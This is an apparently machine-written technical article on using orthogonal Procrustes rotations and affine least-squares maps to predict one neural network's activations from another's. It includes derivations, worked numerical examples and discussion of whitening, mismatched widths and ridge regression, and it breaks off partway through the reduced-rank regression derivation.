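# Orthogonal Procrustes and affine maps as bounds on linear prediction between two models' activations

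## Comparing two models on the same inputs

Orthogonal Procrustes maps and affine maps predict the internal states of one neural network from those of another. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records one vector from each network for every input, and fits a map that brings the first set of vectors as close as possible to the second. The Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect the vectors, while the affine map can multiply them by any matrix and then add a constant. Some people fit these maps to use a tool built for one model on another. Others use them as evidence that separately trained networks have learned the same features, which is much harder to justify.

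### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers and outputs another, which is the network's activation at that layer for a given input. Each entry of the activation is the output of one unit, or neuron. A layer's activation space is the vector space that contains its activations, so a layer with 512 units has a 512-dimensional activation space in which each input corresponds to a point.

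Current language models are transformers, which take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input and keep a separate vector for each token position through all their layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding. Each layer applies a matrix to it, computes something from the result, and adds the output back through another matrix. The vector has from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Comparisons of two language models typically use the residual stream after some layer of each, so "one input" means one token position in one text, or an average over positions.

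### Why the coordinates do not match

Suppose a small network has a layer of two units, and three inputs produce the activations (5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 5). The output layer adds the first unit to twice the second, giving 5, 10 and 15. Suppose we then rotate the activations by about 53 degrees by adjusting the weights that feed the layer. The three activations become (3, 4), (−4, 3) and (−1, 7). If we rotate the output weights by the same angle, they become −1 and 2, and the outputs are still 5, 10 and 15. The network's behaviour and the distances between the three points are unchanged, but the two versions have little in common when compared unit by unit. The first unit used to give 5, 0 and 5, and now gives 3, −4 and −1. Neither new unit alone reproduces the old first unit's values, but 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second recovers them exactly.

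The same trick works on a full transformer block. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the algebra for a block F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinear step. For any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection, so QᵀQ = I), we can replace x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. The input to σ is then W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, as before, and the block's output is QF(x), which adds correctly to the rotated stream Qx. The next block can absorb the rotation in the same way. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms the cancellation numerically to about fourteen decimal places, and finds that a rotation without the compensating change of weights changes the function.

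This holds only if everything that reads from or writes to the vector does so linearly. If each unit passes through its own threshold function, we can reorder the units but generally can't mix them. The type of normalisation also matters. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change, and the following weights can absorb its learned scales. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out one direction in the space.

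The architecture leaves the coordinates free, but training may not leave them wholly arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained 200-million-parameter transformer with a normalisation unaffected by rotation, and the loss barely changed from about 3.02 nats. Yet in ordinary trained transformers, a few coordinates take values up to twenty times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage et al. suspect that Adam, the standard training algorithm, causes this because it rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. But a general preference for the coordinate axes does not put the same feature on the same axis in two different models.

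Separately trained networks can arrange the same inputs in similar ways but end up in different coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) shows this with five autoencoders (networks that compress an input and rebuild it) trained independently on the same handwritten digits. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most. Computing these directions separately for each network gives five nearly identical pictures of the digit clusters, but applying the first network's directions to the other four gives pictures that do not line up. This illustrates the mismatch in a few leading directions but does not measure it.

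### Paired data and the score

Relating two coordinate systems requires points known in both, which paired data supply. The map predicts the target model's activations from the source model's. With n inputs, the source activations form an n × p matrix X and the target activations form an n × q matrix Y, where row i of each comes from the same input. The widths p and q may differ. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such comparisons by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), uses the same layout.

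Both matrices are centred throughout by subtracting each column's mean from that column. An affine map on raw activations is y = Wx + b, where x and y are column vectors. Centring removes the need for b, leaving only W. Since each row of X is an input, the predictions for all inputs are XWᵀ.

The score is R², one minus the squared prediction error divided by the target's squared deviation from its mean, with both sums running over all rows and all dimensions:

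R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for row i, and ȳ is the mean target vector, which is zero after centring. A target with three rows and two dimensions is enough to show how the formula behaves.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) | (0, −2) | | |
| First dimension right, second ignored | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | 6 | 0.75 |
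| The mean every time | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 24 | 0 |
| Rows 1 and 2 exchanged | (−3, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 72 | −2 |

The target's squared deviation is 24, so an error of 6 gives R² = 1 − 6/24 = 0.75. The last line contains the right vectors, but two are matched to the wrong inputs, so it scores far worse than a constant guess. R² can therefore be negative, and it has no lower limit.

The map predicts the first dimension perfectly and the second not at all, so the average of their separate scores would be 0.5. The pooled score is 0.75 because the first dimension holds 18 of the 24 units of variation. In a transformer with a few enormous coordinates that vary across inputs, a map that predicts those coordinates and little else may still score well.

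Negative scores also occur between real models, and one clear case involves a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained separately on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, mostly zero, and its decoder reconstructs the activation as b + Dz. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few or small coefficients. Researchers treat the columns of the dictionary D as candidate features of the model. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that success on this objective does not establish that a feature's label is correct or that the model uses the feature in its computation.

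In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on one copy of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and applied them to copies trained from other random starting points. At every internal site tested, reconstruction was worse than always predicting the mean. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation between the copies on a single batch of activations, which brought the reconstruction score to within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on the model it was trained on.

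### Families of maps

A rotation was enough in that case. It is one member of a series of families, which the table orders from strictest to loosest.

| Family | Prediction from centred X | What the map may change |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of units | XP, with P a reordering | It may change only the order of the units. |
| Rotation or reflection | XQ, with QᵀQ = I | It may turn or flip the axes, but all distances and angles stay the same. |
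| Rotation with one scale factor | cXQ, with c > 0 | It may also enlarge or shrink the whole cloud of points by one common factor. |
| Full affine | XWᵀ, with a constant shift on raw data | It may stretch, shear, merge or delete directions, so that neither distances nor angles need survive. |
| Nonlinear | f(X) | It may also bend the space, treating different regions differently. |

The first three families, as written, need source and target of equal width. Every reordering is a rotation or reflection, and every rotation or reflection is a linear map, but the reverse does not hold. Moving down the table therefore never lowers the best attainable score on the pairs used for fitting. The score can fall on new pairs, because a looser family can also fit more chance patterns in the sample.

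*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) explains why the comparison should not simply use the loosest family of maps. If the source activation determines the input, one can in principle recover the input from it and run the target model on that input. Together, these two steps form a map that predicts the target activation perfectly. Such a map exists whatever the two models have learned, so its existence is uninformative, and the useful thing to measure is how simple a map can be and still predict the target.

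Researchers disagree about how simple the map between two models' activations should be. Klabunde and colleagues recount an argument for treating two activation spaces as equivalent whenever an invertible matrix relates them, because a linear layer placed next could undo the matrix and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Others prefer to allow only rotations. They object that when there are more units than inputs, allowing any invertible matrix makes all full-rank activation matrices equivalent, and that linear changes of coordinates do not all affect training in the same way.

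One approach is to fit several families of maps and look for the strictest one that still performs well. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) defines a good class of maps between brains as one that reaches the highest accuracy available across animals and contains no more functions than that requires. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) similarly uses the sequence of permutation, orthogonal and invertible matrices, but to separate functions inside a single network. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) compares trained models, including Pythia-160M, by fitting reorderings (with sign changes), rotations with one scale factor, and unrestricted linear maps. It measures alignment errors on the models' training data, so they do not test prediction on new inputs.

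### From factor analysis to language models

Psychologists working on factor analysis named the problem of rotating one matrix to fit another after Procrustes, the bandit of Greek myth who stretched or cut his victims to fit his bed. A solution published in 1952 required matrices of full column rank. Peter Schönemann published a general solution without this restriction in 1966.

The idea came to machine learning through translation. A word embedding assigns each word a vector learned from the words that appear near it in text. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that the vectors for numbers and animals form similar patterns in English and Spanish. They fitted an unrestricted matrix on the 5,000 most frequent words and their translations, then tested it on the next 1,000. With embeddings trained on billions of words,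 the correct Spanish word was the nearest neighbour of the mapped English vector for 53% of test words and among the nearest five for 75%. The "almost 90%" in their abstract applies only to the roughly half of the words for which the method's confidence was highest.

Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, argued that the matrix should be a rotation. They compare the two languages to two correct maps of England, one turned by an unknown angle. Their proof assumes that translating a word there and back should return the original vector. This is a reason to prefer a rotation, but it doesn't show that two given spaces actually differ by one. From English to Italian, the share of words correct at the first guess rose from 34% to 37% with rotation alone, and to 43% with a better way of choosing neighbours and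 the removal of weak dimensions. The rotation made a much larger difference with poor data. When fitted only on words spelled identically in both languages, the unrestricted matrix reached 1% accuracy, while the rotation method with its improved neighbour search reached 40%.

Lenc and Vedaldi tested whether mapped activations would still work in a network. They joined the first layers of one vision network to the last layers of another, which is now called stitching. Without a map between them, the combined network misclassified more than 99% of images. With a learned linear layer at the join and a partner network trained on the same images, the error rate was 43% when they joined the networks after the first convolutional layer and 50% after the fifth. The intact network's error rate was 43%. With a partner trained on photographs of places, the error rate after the fifth layer was 65%. They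 trained the joining layer on the classification task rather than on paired activations, so these figures don't show how well a least-squares fit would perform.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) maps between language models trained separately on single languages. Across 36 language pairs, the affine map had a mean squared error of 0.439, compared with 0.689 for the rotation and 0.456 for a small nonlinear network, even though the network is more flexible. The rotation was better than the affine map at identifying the true partner of a mapped vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests the maps on steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Across language models, vision transformers and the image generator SDXL, a vector transferred by a rotation had 81–92% of the effect of one transferred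 by the best linear map. With both maps, the transferred vector sometimes had much less effect than the receiving model's own vector.

Orthogonal and affine maps can rank differently depending on whether one measures squared error, the number of correctly matched pairs, or effects on behaviour. All of these results bear on how much of the target a linear map can recover and what one can conclude from that about the two models.

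## Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

One matrix decomposition is enough to find the best rotation exactly. Take centred source activations X and target activations Y, both of width d. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the d × d matrix Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. For a centred matrix this is also the points' total squared distance from their mean. "Rotation" here includes reflection, except where the two need separating.

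### Deriving the best rotation

*A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem* (Schönemann, 1966) derives the solution using Lagrange multipliers, a calculus method for minimising under a constraint. The steps below follow the derivation in *A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, 2019), which uses only linear algebra.

Write tr for the trace, the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries. Since ‖A‖² = tr(AᵀA), the squared error expands to

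‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖XQ‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY)

A rotation doesn't change the length of any row, so ‖XQ‖² = ‖X‖². Only the last term depends on Q, so minimising the error means maximising tr(QᵀXᵀY).

The matrix XᵀY holds the covariance, times n, of every source unit with every target unit. Its singular value decomposition is XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries σ₁, …, σ_d, the singular values. A trace stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

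tr(QᵀUΣVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUΣ) = Z₁₁σ₁ + … + Z_ddσ_d, with Z = VᵀQᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal itself. Its columns have length one, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum cannot exceed S = σ₁ + … + σ_d. It reaches S when Z is the identity, which means

Q = UVᵀ

Putting this back into the expansion gives the smallest possible error, and from it the score:

minimum error = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S

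R² = (2S − ‖X‖²) / ‖Y‖²

For two given sets of points, the fit depends only on the sum of the singular values. The map sends the source direction uᵢ (the i-th column of U) to the target direction vᵢ, and σᵢ is n times the covariance along that pair. Covariance grows with the spread of the points along both directions, so a few directions with large spread can account for most of the fit.

The solution is unique if XᵀY is nonsingular, as *Accelerated Optimization on Riemannian Manifolds via Discrete Constrained Variational Integrators* (2021) notes. If some of its singular values are zero, the corresponding directions can be rotated freely without changing the error on the fitted pairs. This always happens when there are no more inputs than dimensions, but it may matter little in practice. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) rotates activations for claims in other languages onto those for the same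 claims in English, and the undetermined directions carry at most 1.7% of a held-out activation. Choosing the solution closest to no rotation changed the AUROC for separating true from false claims by less than 0.001 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

### A worked example

Four inputs in two dimensions are enough to do the whole calculation by hand.

| Input | Source | Target | Source after rotation | Squared error |
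|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0 |
| 2 | (−5, 0) | (−3, −4) | (−3, −4) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 5) | (−8, 6) | (−4, 3) | 25 |
| 4 | (0, −5) | (8, −6) | (4, −3) | 25 |

Both sets have mean zero, with ‖X‖² = 100 and ‖Y‖² = 250. The first row of XᵀY is the sum of the targets, each weighted by the first coordinate of its source point, or 5·(3, 4) − 5·(−3, −4) = (30, 40). The second row is 5·(−8, 6) − 5·(8, −6) = (−80, 60).

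These two rows are perpendicular, since 30·(−80) + 40·60 = 0, so we can read off the decomposition. The singular values are the lengths of the rows, 50 and 100. Dividing each row by its length gives Vᵀ, and U is the identity. Q therefore has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is an anticlockwise turn of about 53 degrees.

With S = 150, the formula gives an error of 100 + 250 − 300 = 50, matching the table, and R² = 1 − 50/250 = 0.8. Inputs 3 and 4 land in the right direction but only half as far from the origin as their targets, and no rotation can change that distance.

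### Centring, scale and reflections

Centring accounts for the constant shift. Lawrence and colleagues prove that, for any given rotation, the best shift moves the rotated source mean onto the target mean. Any other shift increases the total squared error by n times the squared distance between the two means after the shift.

Skipping centring can make the fit much worse. Suppose we add (20, 0) to every source and target point in the example, then fit a rotation without centring. The best rotation is about 4 degrees instead of 53, because aligning the two distant means reduces the error more than aligning the points around them. R² falls from 0.8 to 0.35. If we divide the error by the target's raw squared length instead of its squared deviation from the mean, the score is 0.91, so a high score on uncentred activations may reflect little more than a shared offset.

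The next variant multiplies the rotated source by one positive number c. The error becomes

c²‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2cS

The best Q stays the same, because c only multiplies the trace. Setting the derivative 2c‖X‖² − 2S to zero gives c = S/‖X‖², the factor that Crosilla, in *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, traces to a 1970 paper by Schönemann and Carroll. The score is then

R² = S² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²)

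In the example, c is 1.5, which moves inputs 1 and 2 too far out and leaves inputs 3 and 4 short. The error drops to 25 and R² rises to 0.9.

Without the scale factor, R² penalizes differences in size as well as shape, so a source with exactly the target's shape but three times its size gets R² = −3. With the scale factor, the same source gets 1, because the score measures only shape. The scaled score also stays between 0 and 1 and is the same in both directions. The unscaled R² depends on the direction of the map. In the earlier example, the error is 50 either way, but R² is 1 − 50/250 = 0.8 when predicting the target from the source and 1 − 50/100 = 0.5 when predicting the source from the target.

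Published Procrustes scores are hard to compare because they use different formulas. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) uses either the distance ‖XQ − Y‖ or the angle whose cosine is S/(‖X‖‖Y‖), which is about 18 degrees in the example. Both are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, so two networks close to a third cannot be far from each other. This helps when clustering many networks, and a regression R² does not guarantee it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports 1 − ‖XQ − Y‖/‖Y‖, which uses unsquared lengths, so the fit with an R² of 0.8 scores only 0.55.

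Some applications allow only proper rotations, for example because the mirror image of a molecule can be a different molecule. If UVᵀ is a reflection, we flip the sign of the pair of directions with the smallest singular value. Lawrence and colleagues proved that this is the best available choice and that it adds four times that singular value to the squared error. In two dimensions, this increase can be large. If we exchange the targets of inputs 3 and 4, a reflection still scores 0.8, but the best proper rotation scores 0. In several hundred dimensions, the smallest singular value is usually close to zero, so excluding reflections barely increases the error. Reflecting activations is harmless anyway, since the weights can absorb a reflection too.

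### What a rotation cannot repair

A rotation preserves distances, angles and the amount of variance along each direction, and changes only where that direction points. It is invertible, so it loses no information. *Fair Fact-Checking* relies on this to interpret its results. If a classifier works better on rotated activations, the gain cannot come from discarding a distracting part of them.

The same property prevents a rotation from correcting some simple differences between models. Suppose two models represent the same two uncorrelated features, each on its own axis. The first feature has a standard deviation of 10 in the source and 1 in the target, and the second has 1 in the source and 10 in the target. Dividing the first coordinate by ten and multiplying the second by ten converts source to target exactly. But the covariance between source and target is only 10 for each feature, so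 per input S = 20, while ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are both 101. The best rotation scores (40 − 101)/101 = −0.60, and adding a scale factor raises the score to only 0.04. Rotating the large source axis onto the large target axis doesn't help, because those axes carry uncorrelated features.

The variances alone set a limit on the fit. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the singular values of X and t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ … those of Y, which measure how far each cloud spreads along its principal directions. An inequality due to von Neumann implies that

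‖XQ − Y‖² ≥ (s₁ − t₁)² + … + (s_d − t_d)²

for every rotation Q. In the four-point example the right-hand side is exactly 50, so the unequal spreads account for the entire error. This limit doesn't depend on the pairing, and a researcher can compute it before fitting anything. For the two swapped features it is zero, since both clouds have the same pair of spreads. The trouble there is which feature is large, and only paired data can reveal that.

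*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* gives a reason why such differences might count against the claim that two models are alike. If layers read the residual stream linearly and without normalisation, the neighbouring weights can absorb any invertible matrix, so the angles between directions are arbitrary. RMSNorm divides by the vector's length, which removes most of that freedom. Each model's angles then depend on the function it computes, so it is reasonable to compare them. This doesn't explain why two models' angles should agree, because normalisation constrains each model separately. Replacing LayerNorm with a different operation in a small vision transformer did not make the rotation fit any worse relative to the best linear map.

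Preserving angles can also be an advantage. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* gives this as the reason a rotation finds true partners more often than an unrestricted map, which lowers the squared error by stretching some axes more than others. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, found a similar pattern in document search, with one model embedding the documents and another the queries. A rotation generally ranked documents better than an unrestricted linear map when the query model was the stronger of the two, but the unrestricted map could do better when the query model was weaker, perhaps because there was less geometry worth preserving.

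### Whitening before the rotation

Whitening removes differences in size before the fit. With the covariance matrix C_X = XᵀX/n, the whitened source is X C_X^(−1/2), in which every direction has variance one and different directions are uncorrelated. After both spaces have gone through this, the singular values of their cross-covariance are the canonical correlations ρ₁, …, ρ_d, the correlations between best-matched directions. The rotation's score on the whitened data is

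R² = 2 × (average of the ρᵢ) − 1

Both the four-point example and the two swapped features now score 1. As Williams and colleagues point out, full whitening makes two networks equivalent whenever an invertible affine map relates them. It also counts every direction equally, so a direction with a ten-thousandth of the variance, which may be only noise, matters as much as the largest. They therefore mix the whitened and unwhitened versions with a weight α, where α = 1 means centring only and α = 0 means full whitening. They recommend some α above zero because activation covariances are often close to singular.

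A rotation R between whitened spaces predicts the target model's whitened activations. Multiplying by the square root of the target's covariance converts these predictions back to the target's original space, so the complete map is X C_X^(−1/2) R C_Y^(1/2). Its output has exactly the target's covariance, but the map no longer preserves the source's distances and angles. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, this map did better than the plain rotation across language models, whereas removing the ten largest outlier directions made the rotation slightly worse. *StateBridge* (2026), which passes hidden states between language-model agents, proves that its Procrustes step preserves the geometry of the whitened states, not the original ones.

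### Models of different widths

When source and target have different widths p and q, a common fix is to add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, which doesn't change the distances between its rows. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) obtains the same distance measure directly from covariances, without requiring the widths to match.

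When the source has fewer dimensions than the target, padding it is equivalent to fitting a semi-orthogonal matrix, a p × q matrix with QQᵀ = I. This map preserves the source's lengths and angles, and the same closed-form solution applies. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) and *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) use such matrices to transfer the weight changes from fine-tuning to a model of a different width. However, the mapped source fills only p of the target's q dimensions, which limits how well it can predict the target. If the target has 1,000 dimensions of equal variance and the source has 500, R² cannot exceed 0.5, however similar the models are.

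The problem is harder when the source is wider than the target, because Q must drop some of the source's dimensions and ‖XQ‖² depends on which ones it drops. *A generalized power iteration method for solving quadratic problem* (2017) shows that the problem no longer reduces to maximising a trace. In *Orthogonal Rotations to Maximal Agreement for Two or More Matrices*, Ten Berge and Knol (1984) distinguish maximising total covariance from minimising error, which are equivalent when the widths are equal. Zero-padding still finds the map with the largest total covariance, but it may not find the one with the smallest error.

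A simplified version of one of their examples shows the gap. The source points are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the targets are the single numbers 1 and −1. Padding picks the first coordinate and predicts 2 and −2, with a squared error of 2. The unit vector (½, √¾) predicts both targets exactly, because it puts most of its weight on a coordinate that is always zero, which halves the prediction. Finding such solutions takes an iterative algorithm, and Ten Berge and Knol found that the result can depend on the starting point. On 34 small test problems, a start based on the source's smallest directions always reached the best fit, while a random start reached it on the first attempt in 30. For comparing models, the smaller error isn't obviously preferable, since it can come from using unused dimensions to shrink the predictions.

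Another way to handle the mismatch in dimension is to keep the same number of leading principal components from each model and rotate between them. The score then covers only the variance kept. If the components hold 90% of the target's variance and the rotation scores 0.8 on them, it recovers 72% of the target's total variance. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) instead projects a vision model and a language model into a smaller shared space, choosing both projections to maximise agreement there. This measures how well the best-matching parts of the two spaces agree, not how much of the target a map can predict.

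### When dot products nearly agree

If two clouds of points nearly coincide after a rotation, the dot products within each cloud must nearly agree, because rotations preserve dot products. Maystre and colleagues prove the less obvious converse. Let XXᵀ be the n × n matrix of dot products between all pairs of source activations, and YYᵀ the same for the target. With ‖·‖ now the square root of the sum of squares, their theorem is:

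if ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖ ≤ ε, then some rotation Q achieves ‖XQ − Y‖ ≤ (2d)^(1/4) √ε

If the dot products differ by a root-mean-square amount δ over all pairs of inputs, the mean squared distance between a rotated source vector and the matching target vector is at most √(2d) δ. This holds whether or not the activations are centred.

The proof replaces each cloud X with the square root of its dot-product matrix XXᵀ. This root is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is XXᵀ. Its rows have the same dot products as the original points, so they form a rotated copy of the cloud in n dimensions. For two non-negative numbers, (a − b)² ≤ |a² − b²|. A matrix version of this inequality, by Powers and Størmer and later Kittaneh, ensures that similar dot-product matrices have similar square roots. This version uses a different norm, and converting back introduces the factor involving 2d,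 the maximum rank of the difference between the two roots. A final step shows that a rotation within the original d dimensions does at least as well.

The guarantee requires cosine similarities to match closely when the dimension is high. For unit-length vectors with 768 dimensions, the factor √(2d) is about 39. If cosine similarities differ by 0.01, the mean squared distance is at most 0.39, which corresponds to an average cosine of at least 0.80 between mapped vectors and their partners. If they differ by a little over 0.05, the bound reaches 2 and is uninformative, because some rotation always achieves that, even for unrelated vectors.

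No better bound of this form is possible in general. For example, if two one-dimensional inputs have source values 1 and 1 and target values 1 and −1, the only orthogonal maps are keeping the sign and flipping it. Both leave a distance of 2, which equals the theorem's bound. Maystre and colleagues found distances well below the bound for all 21 pairings of seven text-embedding models.

### How far linear readouts can differ

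Activations matter because later layers, or a researcher's classifier, read something from them. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, ask how much two models can differ in what a linear readout extracts. Let z be a list of n values to predict, one per input. For the source they choose the weights w that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w

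and they choose the target's weights v in the same way. The matrix G(X) sets the penalty on the weights. If it is C_X + λI, the result is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The source's predictions are then K_X z, where K_X = X G(X)⁻¹Xᵀ/n.

Now let z be random, with uncorrelated entries of variance one, and let D be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Harvey and colleagues show that D = ‖K_X − K_Y‖². They then relate it to P, the Procrustes distance between X G(X)^(−1/2)/√n and its counterpart for Y. When both K matrices have trace 1,

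P⁴/r ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/r

Here r is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, roughly the number of directions over which the difference spreads, and it is at least 2. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that the readouts are similar on average. For example, if P² is 0.1, D is below 0.2.

The converse requires r to be small as well. With r = 2, a D of 0.01 implies that P² is below about 0.14. With r = 100, it implies only that P² is below 1, out of a maximum of 2. Many small differences can thus add up to a large Procrustes distance while changing the average readout very little in absolute terms. The contrast is smaller than these figures suggest, because D cannot exceed 0.04 at r = 100, so 0.01 is already a quarter of its maximum.

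Two conditions limit how far this result applies to a score on raw activations. First, P is the ordinary Procrustes distance, up to a common scale, only when G is the same multiple of the identity for both models. For ridge regression, P is the distance after partial whitening. Second, the average is over random targets, but real labels tend to be similar for similar inputs, so two models may differ more on a particular task than the average suggests. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues) defines a distance as the largest gap between ridge predictions over all targets of limited size, though Harvey and colleagues show that the formula used to compute it equals the average D. With a positive ridge penalty, that distance is zero only if a rotation relates the two sets of activations after each has been centred and scaled to the same overall size.

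## Full affine alignment

In the full affine map y = Wx + b, W can be any q × p matrix, so the two models can differ in width without padding. Ordinary least squares gives an exact formula for the best affine map, just as there is an exact formula for the best rotation.

### Deriving the map

Start with raw activations and hold W fixed. The error on input i is yᵢ − Wxᵢ − b, and the total squared error is smallest when b is the average of yᵢ − Wxᵢ:

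b = ȳ − Wx̄

With this intercept, the error becomes (yᵢ − ȳ) − W(xᵢ − x̄). We can therefore fit W on centred activations and work out b afterwards. From here on, X and Y are centred again.

W now has to minimise ‖Y − XWᵀ‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives XᵀXWᵀ = XᵀY, and if XᵀX has an inverse,

Wᵀ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

To check that this is a minimum, let E = Y − XWᵀ be the matrix of errors. The equation means that XᵀE = 0, so the errors are uncorrelated with every source unit. If we change W by any matrix D, the squared error becomes ‖E‖² + ‖XDᵀ‖², which is at least ‖E‖².

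In the four-point example from the previous section, XᵀX is 50 times the identity, so Wᵀ is XᵀY/50, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−1.6, 1.2). The first row is the same as the rotation's. The second is twice as long as the rotation's second row, which moves inputs 3 and 4 out to their targets and raises R² from 0.8 to 1. This perfect fit is less impressive than it looks, because the inputs are two opposite pairs and an affine map can fit any targets arranged in opposite pairs.

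When some source units are redundant, XᵀX has no inverse and many matrices give the same predictions on the fitted pairs. *On Reduced Rank Regression* (Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven, 2026) replaces the inverse with the pseudo-inverse, which gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

### The linear ceiling

The errors are uncorrelated with the source, so they are also uncorrelated with the predictions Ŷ = XWᵀ. The target's variation therefore splits as ‖Y‖² = ‖Ŷ‖² + ‖E‖², and R² on the fitted pairs is ‖Ŷ‖²/‖Y‖².

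The linear ceiling is the same ratio for the whole data distribution. Let Σxx and Σyy be the covariance matrices of source and target over that distribution, Σxy the matrix of covariances between source and target units, and Σyx its transpose. (With two subscripts, Σ is a covariance matrix, not the diagonal matrix of singular values used earlier.) Then

linear ceiling = tr(Σyx Σxx⁻¹ Σxy) / tr(Σyy)

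The numerator is the variance of the best affine prediction, and the denominator is the total variance of the target. With one source unit and one target unit, the formula reduces to the squared correlation between them.

The formula uses only variances and covariances, so it holds whatever the distributions of the two models' activations. If source and target are jointly Gaussian, no nonlinear map can exceed the ceiling, but otherwise one may. With sample covariances, the formula gives the score on the pairs used for fitting, which tends to be higher than the ceiling when there are few pairs.

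The split also means that affine predictions vary less than the target. At an R² of 0.5, the mapped vectors have half the target's variance and lie closer to its mean. A rotation's output has the same variance as the source, however poor the fit.

### What the affine map may do to the space

The singular value decomposition W = ADBᵀ splits the action of any matrix into three steps. Bᵀ rotates the source, the diagonal matrix D multiplies each axis by its own factor dᵢ, and A rotates the result into the target's coordinates. For a rotation, every dᵢ is 1. The affine map can also stretch a direction (dᵢ above 1), shrink it (dᵢ below 1) or discard it (dᵢ = 0).

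Least squares can shrink a weight to correct a difference in scale or to reduce the effect of noise. Suppose a target unit carries a feature with variance 1, and a source unit carries the same feature plus independent noise of variance 1. The best weight is the covariance divided by the source's variance, or ½, which gives an R² of 0.5. Passing the source value through unchanged gives an R² of 0. A small weight may therefore mean that the source represents the feature on a larger scale, or that it represents it with more noise.

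An affine map can discard source directions, which a rotation between spaces of equal width cannot do. Wu and Pillow (2025) call these directions "private dimensions" in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial on predicting one brain region's activity from another's. Private dimensions may hold most of the source's variance without lowering the score. Adding fifty units of unrelated activity to the source would not change the highest score a linear map could reach.

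The affine map can also change the angle between two perpendicular source directions. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features of variance 1 lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the source, and along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) in the target, about 37 degrees apart. The affine map predicts the target perfectly. A rotation has to keep the two directions perpendicular, so the best one scores 0.79.

### Ridge and reduced-rank regression

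Two common variants restrict how freely W can do these things. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖W‖² to the squared error, which changes the solution to

Wᵀ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The ridge penalty multiplies the unpenalised weights along each principal direction of the source by s²/(s² + λ), where s is that direction's singular value. With λ = 100, a direction with s² = 10,000 keeps 99% of its weight, one with s² = 100 keeps half, and one with s² = 1 keeps about 1%. Ridge therefore relies mainly on the source directions with large singular values. Researchers usually choose λ by testing several values on pairs left out of the fit.

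Reduced-rank regression instead limits the number of dimensions that can pass through the map. For any matrix M with rank at most k,

‖Y − XM‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XM‖²

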